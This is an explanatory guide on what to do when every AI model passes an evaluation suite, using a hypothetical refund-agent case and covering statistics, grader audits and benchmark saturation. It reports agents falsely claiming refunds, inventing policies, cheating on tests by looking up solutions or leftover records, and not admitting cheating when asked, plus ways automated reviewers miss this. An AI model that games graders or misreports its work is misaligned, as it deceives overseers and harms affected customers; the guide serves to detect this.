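# What to do when every AI model passes the evaluation suite

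## What it means when every candidate passes

An evaluation suite is a set of test cases that a team runs on an AI model to judge how well it does some kind of work. Companies run suites to choose between models on the market, and developers run them to decide whether to release a new one. Both uses depend on scores that differ between good models and worse ones. Increasingly, every model gets nearly everything right, so the team can't use the scores to decide.

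A hypothetical online retailer receives 100,000 refund tickets a month and wants an AI agent to handle them. To test agents, it writes 60 *tasks*, each a test case with a defined input and a defined criterion of success. In one task, a simulated customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, and the agent succeeds if it refunds the right amount to the right account. A *trial* is one attempt by a model at one task. The *grader* is the code, model or person that decides whether the trial succeeded.

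A single task can have several graders. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a refund task as an example. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was processed, and that the ticket was resolved. A second model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had looked up.

The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including every message and tool call. It can differ from the outcome, as when an agent writes that a refund is on its way but the database holds no refund. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model tools and lets it act in steps, such as looking up the order, reading the policy, issuing the refund, and writing to the customer. The company's *candidates* are models running inside such scaffolds, so a score applies to the model and scaffold together.

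The company sets a passing mark of 95%, which is 57 tasks out of 60, and runs each task once on three candidates. A passes 59, B passes 60 and C passes 58. Every candidate meets the mark, which makes this an *all-green suite*. B costs $0.10 a ticket and C costs $0.04, or $10,000 a month against $4,000. If B and C are equally good, choosing B wastes $6,000 a month. But a mishandled ticket costs the company $12, so C is more expensive overall if it mishandles enough more tickets than B.

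### Four explanations

The candidates may really be equal on refund work. No single observation establishes this, but the company could grow more confident of it if the candidates still tied after it added more and harder tasks and checked the graders, and if people reading the transcripts found no difference in how the candidates worked.

Models that solve the same problems can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups, describes a way to detect such differences. The researchers had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts, using only correct solutions to easy problems, and used the comparisons to predict how the models would do on harder problems. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the easy scores alone. The method failed in some periods,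 notably when the first reasoning models appeared, so similar transcripts are only modest evidence of equal ability.

The tasks may instead be too easy. One sign is that a model the company already knows to be worse, such as the one it gave up on last year, also passes. Another is that scores fall sharply on harder tasks in the same field. For example, τ-bench is a widely used family of tests in which agents serve simulated customers. Its maker, Sierra, says leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on a single try. When Sierra added banking tasks that require an agent to search a large body of documents, the best model passed 25.5% of them. Some months later, the leading model still passed only 37.4%.

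An easy suite can also hide an improvement that a team would have paid for. Anthropic's engineers describe how Qodo, a code-review startup, was at first unimpressed by the model Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests asked for code in one shot, but the model had improved on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo saw the improvement only after it built new tests.

A tie can also come from having too few tasks or trials. Suppose a candidate mishandles one ticket in a hundred. If the 60 tasks are typical tickets, it has about a 55% chance of passing all of them (0.99 to the power of 60). On live traffic it would mishandle 1,000 tickets a month and cost the company $12,000. A tie suggests this explanation if the order of the candidates changes when you rerun the suite, or if running each task several times reveals a gap that one run did not show.

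*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind among current models. The researchers wrote three close variants of each of 136 questions that most people find easy, then had 18 models answer every version six times. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, which looks like a tie. But the calculated rate at which those five would answer all four versions correctly four times in a row ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The spread on ordinary work may well be smaller, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, but a single run would not have shown it in either case.

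Finally, some passes may be false, meaning that the grader recorded a success but the agent did not do the job. This is especially likely in refund work, because the right answer on some tickets is to refuse. τ-bench includes such requests, for instance a change to a non-refundable air ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of the previous year. An agent that does nothing leaves the booking unchanged, which is the correct end state for an impossible request.

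Agents that do act can also earn false passes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined the successes of three models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successes contained a violation, such as an invented policy or a false claim to have done something. Excluding those successes changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though the researchers did examine 131 cases by hand.

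A company can look for false passes by reading transcripts of passing runs and by checking whether an agent that does nothing scores above zero. The tasks themselves may also be faulty. According to the benchmark page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the benchmark's 50 tasks have known problems in grading or specification, including wrong answer keys.

Such faults also produce false failures. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive scaffold. B leads C by two tasks in the company's results, and two such grading errors would erase the lead.

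More than one explanation can be true at once. An agent that does nothing passes a task with an impossible request partly because the grader is weak and partly because the task requires so little. Fixing the grader may leave valid but easy tasks on which the candidates still tie.

### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers call a suite *saturated* when its top scores bunch near the ceiling and no longer separate the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks (published suites that many teams share), sets two conditions for saturation. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, the benchmark has *stagnated*.

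Models can get nearly equal scores on an easy test or a hard one, and customer support benchmarks seem to include examples of both. On Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing firm, the top three models score 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%. Two of the three have "Flash" in their names, a label makers usually give to smaller, cheaper models, which suggests the tasks are no longer hard. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, three different models lead with 51.3%, 50.7% and 50.5%. Their scores are about as close together as those of the telecom leaders, but they fail nearly half the tasks.

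A saturated suite needs harder tasks, but a stagnated suite is already difficult enough, and making it harder would probably lower all the scores together. Akhtar and colleagues list other possible causes of stagnation: a limit that current models share, noise in the measurement, a suite too insensitive to detect real differences, or flaws in the tasks. Scores may also spread out again as later models are tested, without any change to the suite. Scores on the banking tasks have already risen from Sierra's 37.4% to 51.3%, although the two organisations may have run the models under different conditions.

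In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because people rarely know the highest score a suite allows. A task with a wrong answer key can keep a perfect agent below 100%, so models stuck at 90% may already have passed every task that can be passed. The refund company's candidates scored 58, 59 and 60 out of 60, so it knows a perfect score is possible, but it doesn't yet know whether the candidates are statistically distinguishable.

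### What the suite is for

Whether it is a problem that every candidate passes depends on what the suite is for. Anthropic's engineers distinguish two kinds. A *capability suite* shows what a model can do, and it should start with tasks that models often fail. A *regression suite* shows whether something that used to work has broken, so models should pass nearly all of it. Once every candidate passes a capability suite, it can no longer measure improvement, because a better model cannot score higher. The same result is expected on a regression suite, and the team knows to look for a fault if a score drops.

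*Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) tells developers that if they pass 100% of their tests, they are probably not challenging the system enough, and that a 70% pass rate might be more meaningful. That is sound advice for a capability suite, but a 70% pass rate on a regression suite would be alarming, because a support agent that fails 30% of the tasks it used to handle is broken. Teams often move tasks from the capability suite to the regression suite once models have mastered them.

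The refund company has confused the two jobs. The 95% passing mark tests whether a candidate is good enough to consider, and all three are. The company also wants the same 60 tasks to show which candidate is best, but a suite that every candidate passes can't do that.

Saturation can also be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that scores near the ceiling of a valid test may mean that models have mastered the task. Zhu and colleagues split validity into two parts that a team can check separately. *Task validity* means that an agent can pass the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that a pass from the grader indicates success. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench passed without any knowledge of ticketing rules, which shows that the test lacked task validity.

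Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, says that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". People learn something definite about what AI can now do even from a benchmark that models max out on the day of its release. His colleague Tom Adamczewski adds that it would be much worse if every benchmark were saturated. Both are right, for different purposes. A company that wants to know whether AI can handle routine refunds at all has learned a good deal from its 60 tasks, provided the passes are real. If the tasks also cover the hard tickets and the candidates still tie, the company can choose C on price.

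### The order of the steps

The easiest checks use the 180 transcripts the company already has, 60 from each candidate. The company should first work out whether 60 trials per candidate could have revealed a difference large enough to matter, which takes only arithmetic. It should then audit the passes. Husain and Shankar suggest that developers start by spending 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs, and the company could read far more in an afternoon. After that, it can learn more from the same tasks by running them repeatedly and recording more than pass or fail.

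Writing new tasks is worthwhile only after the audit. Some should be harder, and some should be kept hidden from the models and from the people tuning them. New tasks are slow and expensive to write and verify, and models can master them before they are even released. Adamczewski and his collaborators designed MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, to be very hard, but models had mastered many of its early tasks before its release. Auditing first also keeps a team from copying an undiscovered fault in its grader into every new task.

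Trials on live traffic come last. They show how real customers fare, which tests with simulated customers can't, but Anthropic's engineers note that comparing two versions on real users takes days or weeks and needs enough traffic for a clear result. During that time, the weaker candidate is handling real refunds, and each one it gets wrong costs the company $12.

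## Checking whether the scores can separate the candidates

Choosing C over B saves the refund company $6,000 a month, but one extra percentage point of failures would cost it $12,000. C therefore stops being the better buy once its failure rate is half a percentage point higher than B's. That half point is the *smallest difference that matters*, the smallest gap in quality that would change the decision.

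The gap needed to justify B doesn't depend on monthly volume. B costs 6 cents more per ticket, which is 0.5% of the $12 lost on a mishandled one, so a company with a tenth of the traffic would need the same gap. But if a mishandled ticket cost $120, a gap of 0.05 percentage points would be enough. A team should set this threshold before it looks at the scores, because people who already have a favourite can easily find a threshold that suits it.

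But the half point refers to live tickets, and the suite contains 60 tasks that the company wrote itself. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a suite as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and most statistical methods for evaluations rest on that assumption. If the company wrote many tasks about cracked kettles and few about fraud, its uncertainty is larger than any of these methods will show.

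### What 60 tasks can show

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true success rate 95% of the time. The textbook method extends the range 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For B, p is 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. That would mean B never fails, which 60 tasks can't prove. C's interval runs up to 101.2%, which is impossible.

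Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova describe both faults in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). They simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known success rates and found that the textbook intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval (1927), which stays sensible for scores near 100%.

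| Candidate | Tasks passed | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 of 60 | 95.1% to 101.6% | 91.1% to 99.7% |
| B | 60 of 60 | 100% to 100% | 94.0% to 100% |
| C | 58 of 60 | 92.1% to 101.2% | 88.6% to 99.1% |

All three models could have a true success rate of 97%. But B could also be at 99.5% and C at 90%, in which case C would fail 20 times as often as B.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for perfect scores like B's. After n tasks with no failures, failure rates up to about 3/n are still plausible. A candidate that fails on a share p of tickets passes 60 typical tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^60, which drops to 5% only when p reaches 4.9%. So B's perfect score is compatible with almost 4,900 mishandled tickets a month, at a cost of about $58,000. (The Wilson interval allows a failure rate of 6% because it is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of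 error at each end.) To bring the limit down to half a percentage point, B would need to pass 600 tasks without a failure, and testing for rare but serious harms takes far more.

### Comparing the candidates task by task

All three candidates attempted the same 60 tasks, so the company can compare them task by task instead of by total score. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty. A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, and a paired comparison removes the effect of that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) confirms this pattern in real results, where models with similar totals also tend to do similarly on individual questions.

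McNemar's test, published in 1947, is the standard paired test for pass-or-fail tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version to check whether a model has got worse after being modified to run more efficiently. The test uses only the tasks on which the two models disagree. B and C disagree on two tasks, and B passes both. If the candidates were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip, and two flips land the same way half the time, so this result is no evidence of a difference.

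Five coin flips all land the same way one time in 16, or 6.3%, and six do so one time in 32, or 3.1%. By the usual 5% standard, C would have to fail six tasks that B passes for the gap to be significant. If B failed one task that C passed, C would have to fail eight that B passes. Five would be enough if the company had decided beforehand to test only whether C is worse, which is how Kübler and colleagues set up their test. But three candidates make three pairs, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. A common correction divides the 5% by three, which raises the requirement from six tasks to seven.

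Two candidates that both meet the company's passing mark cannot differ significantly on these 60 tasks. The mark is 57 passes, so each candidate can fail at most three tasks. The largest possible difference is therefore one candidate passing every task and the other failing three. If the two were equally good, chance alone would make three disagreements all favor the same candidate a quarter of the time.

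### How many tasks it would take

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks that a comparison needs. For two models that attempt each task once, and whose failures are unrelated, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and d is the gap between them. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, which is called the test's *power*.

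Separating a 98% candidate from a 95% candidate takes about 585 tasks per model. Separating 98.5% from 98%, the half-point gap that matters to the refund company, takes about 10,800. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks. By the same formula, a suite of about 60 tasks could reliably separate a 98% candidate only from one at 84% or below.

Pairing lowers these numbers most when the candidates rarely disagree. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made 40 comparisons among five small open models and found that unpaired tests needed a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as paired ones. If B and C disagreed on 3% of tasks, close to the two in 60 seen so far, the company would need about 9,400 paired tasks to detect a half-point gap. If they disagreed on 1%, it would need about 3,100. In the best case, where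 C fails every task that B fails plus another half a percent of tasks, it would still need about 1,560. Teams that use an off-the-shelf calculator should check how it handles pairing, because three of the five tools and formulas that Kotawala tried give half the right number of tasks if the user simply multiplies their output by a standard correction.

Large public benchmarks have the same limits. None of the gaps of two points or less in Kotawala's 40 comparisons met the standard of 5% and 80%. Two of the models were 0.46 points apart, close to the refund company's half point, on 10,042 questions. That gap was significant under one version of McNemar's test but not under another. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

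Running both B and C on 10,800 tasks would cost about $1,500 at their prices per ticket. Writing and checking the tasks, even at $10 each, would cost $108,000, or 18 months of the savings that the company hopes to get from C. Harder tasks are usually a better investment than more of the same, because they can widen the gap between the candidates' scores and so reduce the number of tasks needed.

### Related tasks and repeated trials

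These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the company's staff thought of 12 situations and wrote five variants of each. A candidate that refunds one cracked kettle correctly will probably refund the other four, so the variants add less information than five unrelated tasks. The *design effect* measures this loss as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per situation and ρ is the correlation between results within a situation. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 60 tasks provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. A perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of about 14%.

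The loss can be large on real benchmarks. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied a maths benchmark that contains many variants of each problem template. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, but by 9.2 points when the 100 problems were 10 variants each of 10 templates. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike than variants of the same maths template, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random.

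A suite with only a few situations gives a poor estimate of its own ρ. Qiu addressed this on the coding benchmark by using other systems' earlier results on the same tasks, and results from three systems worked nearly as well as results from ten. The refund company could do the same with any models it has tested before.

The grouping of questions also affects comparisons between models. Kotawala looked at neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine pairs fell short of the 5% and 80% standard, and six did after a correction for grouping by subject.

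It is tempting to get a larger sample by running each task several times. Five runs of 60 tasks make 300 trials, and if B passed them all, the rule of three would seem to put its failure rate below 1%. But the 300 trials still cover only 60 tasks. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between trials of the same task / K) / n

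K is the number of trials per task. Raising K shrinks only the second part, while adding tasks shrinks both.

The second part is often small. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. Treating the repeated runs as separate problems would have made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly reports that, with a fixed number of calls to a model, repeating every item three times was 1.6 to 2.4 times more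 error-prone than adding new items first.

This may not hold for support agents. Zhou and colleagues used a low-randomness setting and problems that a model answers in one turn. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, results varied more between trials of the same scenario than between scenarios on all nine metrics. A test in which a refund agent talks to a simulated customer over several turns may be closer to a voice-agent test than to a programming test. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per task, which is enough to estimate both parts of the variance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards body NIST, describes statistical models that estimate both parts along with each task's difficulty.

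### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues have tried to measure saturation with a single number. Their *saturation index* compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff)

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. The researchers call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high. They use the square root of the number of tasks as the effective sample size, n_eff. The benchmarks in their study range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand tasks, and using the full number would have given the largest ones tiny standard errors and very low indices.

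That choice determines the result for the refund suite. With the third-place model, C, standing in for the fifth, the index is a high 0.77 if n_eff is the square root of 60 and a low 0.13 if n_eff is 60. Taking the square root counts 60 tasks as fewer than eight, so a gap of two tasks looks like noise.

Even the lower figure doesn't mean that the suite separates the candidates. The researchers treat models as statistically similar when R is at most 1.96, and an R of 1.96 gives an index of 0.02. Most of the range they label low, from 0.01 to 0.3, therefore covers models that are statistically similar by their own criterion. The formula also ignores pairing. It shares the fault Bowyer and colleagues found in the textbook interval, because B's perfect score adds nothing to the standard error.

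The index also doesn't test whether the top scores are near the ceiling, the second of the researchers' two conditions for saturation. They take the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top models all score about 50% can get as high an index as one on which they all score 99%. A team has to look at the scores themselves to tell whether a benchmark is saturated or progress on it has stalled.

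Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, and 14 of those were very high. These counts depend heavily on using the square root of the number of tasks. When the researchers used the full number instead, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, but most of the others moved just one category and the ranking changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92). The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

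The researchers then looked for properties that predict saturation. In a regression that included all of them, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the effect of age alone was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target. This fits the data, but the study can't show that it is the cause. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test set reduces the standard error and so lowers the index for any given gap.

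Several common safeguards, including open-ended answers and tests in several languages, had no reliable effect. Private test sets had no reliable effect either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, so this is weak evidence about whether secrecy helps. Expert-curated benchmarks did seem to hold up better than others of a similar age.

### When to accept a tie

A high index shows that a suite has failed to separate the models, but the models may still differ. A suite of five easy tasks would give almost any set of good models an index near 1. Similarly, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result can occur when two systems are equal or when the test is too small to detect a difference between them.

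To show that two candidates are close enough, a team needs to choose a margin in advance and calculate an interval for the difference between them. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides, the candidates are *equivalent*. If the interval only rules out that one candidate is worse by more than the margin, that candidate is *non-inferior*. The refund company needs only non-inferiority from C, because it would be happy for the cheaper candidate to be better. It would need equivalence to treat two candidates at the same price as interchangeable.

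People often claim equivalence without doing this. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, none of which had a numerical margin stated in advance. Equal scores were also poor evidence that the models behaved alike. Singh compared results task by task in 1,707 cases. The compressed model and the original had identical scores in 145 of them, but had passed different tasks in 128 of those.

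The margin should be chosen to suit the decision. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five points to test whether eight models near the ceiling are equivalent. Each model answers 62 questions, about the same number as in the refund suite. Five points is small compared with the gap of 30 to 48 points between those models and the next group, but for the refund company it would be worth $60,000 a month.

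A difference can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly better in one language than the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within a margin of 10 points.

This is the first point at which the company can stop testing. If the whole interval for the difference between two candidates lies within plus or minus the smallest difference that matters, the company can treat them as tied and choose on price, speed or supplier risk. To do so, it needs to trust its graders and believe that the tasks resemble its tickets.

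The refund company can't stop yet. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, puts C anywhere from about 3 points better than B to about 11 points worse. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reverses the equivalence test by reporting the tightest margin the data support. For C, that margin would be about 11 points, but the company needs half a point.

Singh's formula for the number of tasks is (1.64 + 0.84)² times the disagreement rate, divided by the square of the margin. With 3% disagreement and a margin of half a point, it gives about 7,420 tasks, assuming that B and C are truly equal. That many tasks would give 80% power to show non-inferiority. Singh also uses the same number for equivalence, but the estimate can then fall outside the margin in either direction, so the power is only about 60%, and 80% would take about 10,300 tasks. If C were really a quarter of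 a point worse than B, it would still be the better buy, but showing non-inferiority would take almost 30,000 tasks.

Companies with less at stake can accept a tie after far fewer tasks. If a mishandled ticket cost $1, the smallest difference that matters would be 6 points, and a couple of hundred varied tasks would probably be enough.

If the refund company had to sign a contract today, it should choose B. Bowyer and colleagues' simple Bayesian method starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. On the company's results, it gives about an 83% chance that B's lead over C is more than half a point. But if C's two failures turned out to be grading errors, the same calculation would make C the better choice because of its price.

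## Checking that the passes are real

Nobody has yet checked C's two failures or the 118 passes of B and C. Auditing those results could break the tie before the company writes any new tasks.

A tie can consist largely of false passes. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles in *Every Model Cheats*. The models could search the web, and the first round had no rule against looking up solutions. Four models passed 19 or 20 puzzles. The researchers then discounted every pass in which a model had looked for a published solution or for the answer in the test's own files, which left the four with 8, 11, 15 and 15 passes. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance, so the gap between 8 and 15 is probably real.

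False failures matter more as scores rise. Suppose two tasks in a suite of 100 are broken, so even a perfect agent fails them. Those two tasks account for 4% of a model's failures when it scores 50%, and two thirds when it scores 97%. Anthropic's engineers advise that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it in every one of many trials.

### How to audit the results

The refund company should read all 180 transcripts, 3 failures and 177 passes, which would take two to four and a half hours at the pace that Husain and Shankar suggest. The usual advice is to read every failure and a random sample of the passes, but a sample can easily miss false passes. If three of C's 58 passes were false, a random 20 of them would include none of the three 27% of the time. With a larger suite, a team can sample the passes and use the rule of three again. If it reads 60 random passes and finds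 nothing wrong, up to 5% of the passes could still be false. It should sample each candidate separately, because one may have far more false passes than another. Any pass that took far fewer steps than the other candidates needed is also worth reading.

For each pass, the reader compares the agent's words with its actions and the final state of the database to check whether the agent did the work or found the answer some other way. Hiding the candidates' names helps, since someone who hopes to buy C may look harder for faults in B.

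For each failure, the reader checks whether the grader rejected a correct solution. Anthropic describes tasks with this flaw in a suite built by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. The instructions asked models to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions failed, while those that ignored the target did better.

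Some failures are harder to classify. On one flight-booking task in τ²-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the grader failed the model. A retailer might not want its refund agent to do this, so it has to decide its policy on loopholes before it can judge whether such a failure is false. If two people who know the work would reach different verdicts on the same transcript, the task needs rewriting.

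Next, the company should run a *reference solution*, a known correct answer, through the grader. This shows that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a right answer. The company should also try a known wrong answer, such as a refund of the right amount to the wrong account, to check that the grader rejects it.

After fixing a grader, the team should re-grade every candidate, including those whose transcripts looked fine, and recompute the ranking. If it saved the final state of each trial, it can do this without running the models again. It does need to rerun them if the fault was in the task or the test environment, because a better grader can't correct for that. For example, in some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining records left over from earlier trials.

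### The refund company's audit

The company reads all 180 transcripts. A's one failure and C's two are genuine mistakes. But in three of C's passes, C told the customer that the refund was on its way and never issued it. On those tasks, the grader had checked only the message.

The company changes the grader to check for the refund itself and re-grades all three candidates. A and B did issue the refunds, so they stay at 59 and 60. C falls from 58 to 55, or 91.7%, which is below the passing mark.

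C now fails five tasks that B passes, one fewer than the six the paired test requires. Newcombe's method, which ignores the pairing, puts C between about 0.7 and 18 points behind B. Even the low end exceeds the half point that would justify B's price. The three false passes may all come from one habit, which would make them weaker evidence than three unrelated mistakes. Still, B is clearly the better choice on this evidence, and the company learned this without writing any new tasks.

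### What automated review finds and misses

If a suite has thousands of long transcripts, people can't read them all in full, so many evaluators have a model read them first. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes one free tool for this, Inspect Scout, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs.

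CAISI has also published advice from building its own reviewer. It started with a version that flagged anything suspicious, because people can discard false alarms but can't recover missed cases. The reviewer became more reliable once CAISI told it the intended solution and whether the agent had passed, and gave it examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI had several models review each transcript, and their disagreements showed where the rules were unclear. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends making the reviewer cite the passages it relies on, which reduces false claims and lets a person check each claim quickly.

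Automated review can find false failures as well as false passes. When AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests, it found refusals and faults in the agents' use of tools. A model that refuses a task, or whose tool breaks, gets the same zero as one that tried and couldn't do it.

But the reviewers also miss some misbehaviour. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge model overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a search for suspicious patterns, had the judge reconsider the matches, and sent the remaining disagreements to a person. METR (2025) published agent transcripts that included 8,229 runs in which it had detected no misbehaviour, though nobody had read them. Based on a sample that people did read, it expected about 6% of the labels to be wrong. At that rate, about 11 of the refund company's 177 passes would be mislabelled,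 which is several times the number needed to change the ranking.

A reviewer that reads one transcript at a time also misses patterns that appear only across many. A refund reference number looks harmless in one transcript, but the same number in 20 transcripts would suggest that the agent was making it up. Researchers at DebugML designed their tool Meerkat to address this weakness.

Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI treats its automated counts of cheating as lower bounds and still has people review transcripts for every capability result it publishes.

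Finally, transcripts reveal a loophole only if an agent has used it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists flaws that transcript review can expose, such as a test environment that leaks the answer or a grader that accepts a list of every possible answer. A team also has to inspect its graders directly, because a later model may exploit a flaw that no current model has used.

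### OpenAI's two audits

The best-documented audits of this kind concern two coding benchmarks. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a model must fix a real problem in open-source software, and the grader checks the fix with tests the model can't see. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older tasks and keeping the sound ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

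OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the task never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the task hadn't asked for. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

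The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where false failures are most likely. It still comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks fairly, the real ceiling was about 83.6%, less than three points above the best score. The audit provides little evidence about false passes, because it left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had checked Pro for leaked answers and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified.

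OpenAI later audited the replacement, after the top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter used the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

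Many of the faults were again tests that were too strict or instructions that left out what the tests required. But some tests were too lax, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%. Teams that rely on automated review may therefore miss false passes.

The top score of 80.3% means the leading model passed 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, and the agents 531. By those counts, the model passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Lax tests can't explain all of these passes. Some probably came from guessing an unstated requirement or from having seen the original fix.

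A replacement suite needs the same audit as the original, preferably before anyone relies on its scores. A low initial score can mean that the tasks are hard for current models or that some of them are broken. OpenAI based its first recommendation on a check for leaked answers, which could not show whether the tests accepted correct solutions.

Smaller suites can have larger errors. Anthropic's correction on CORE-Bench raised the score from 42% to 95% and involved more than the rounding fault described earlier. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that no agent could reproduce exactly. The scaffold changed too, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from the grading. To a buyer, a competing model tested before such a fix may look much worse than it is.

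### Answers the model has already seen

*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. It produces false passes that are hard to spot in a transcript, because a model that has memorized the answer may just appear to work quickly and well.

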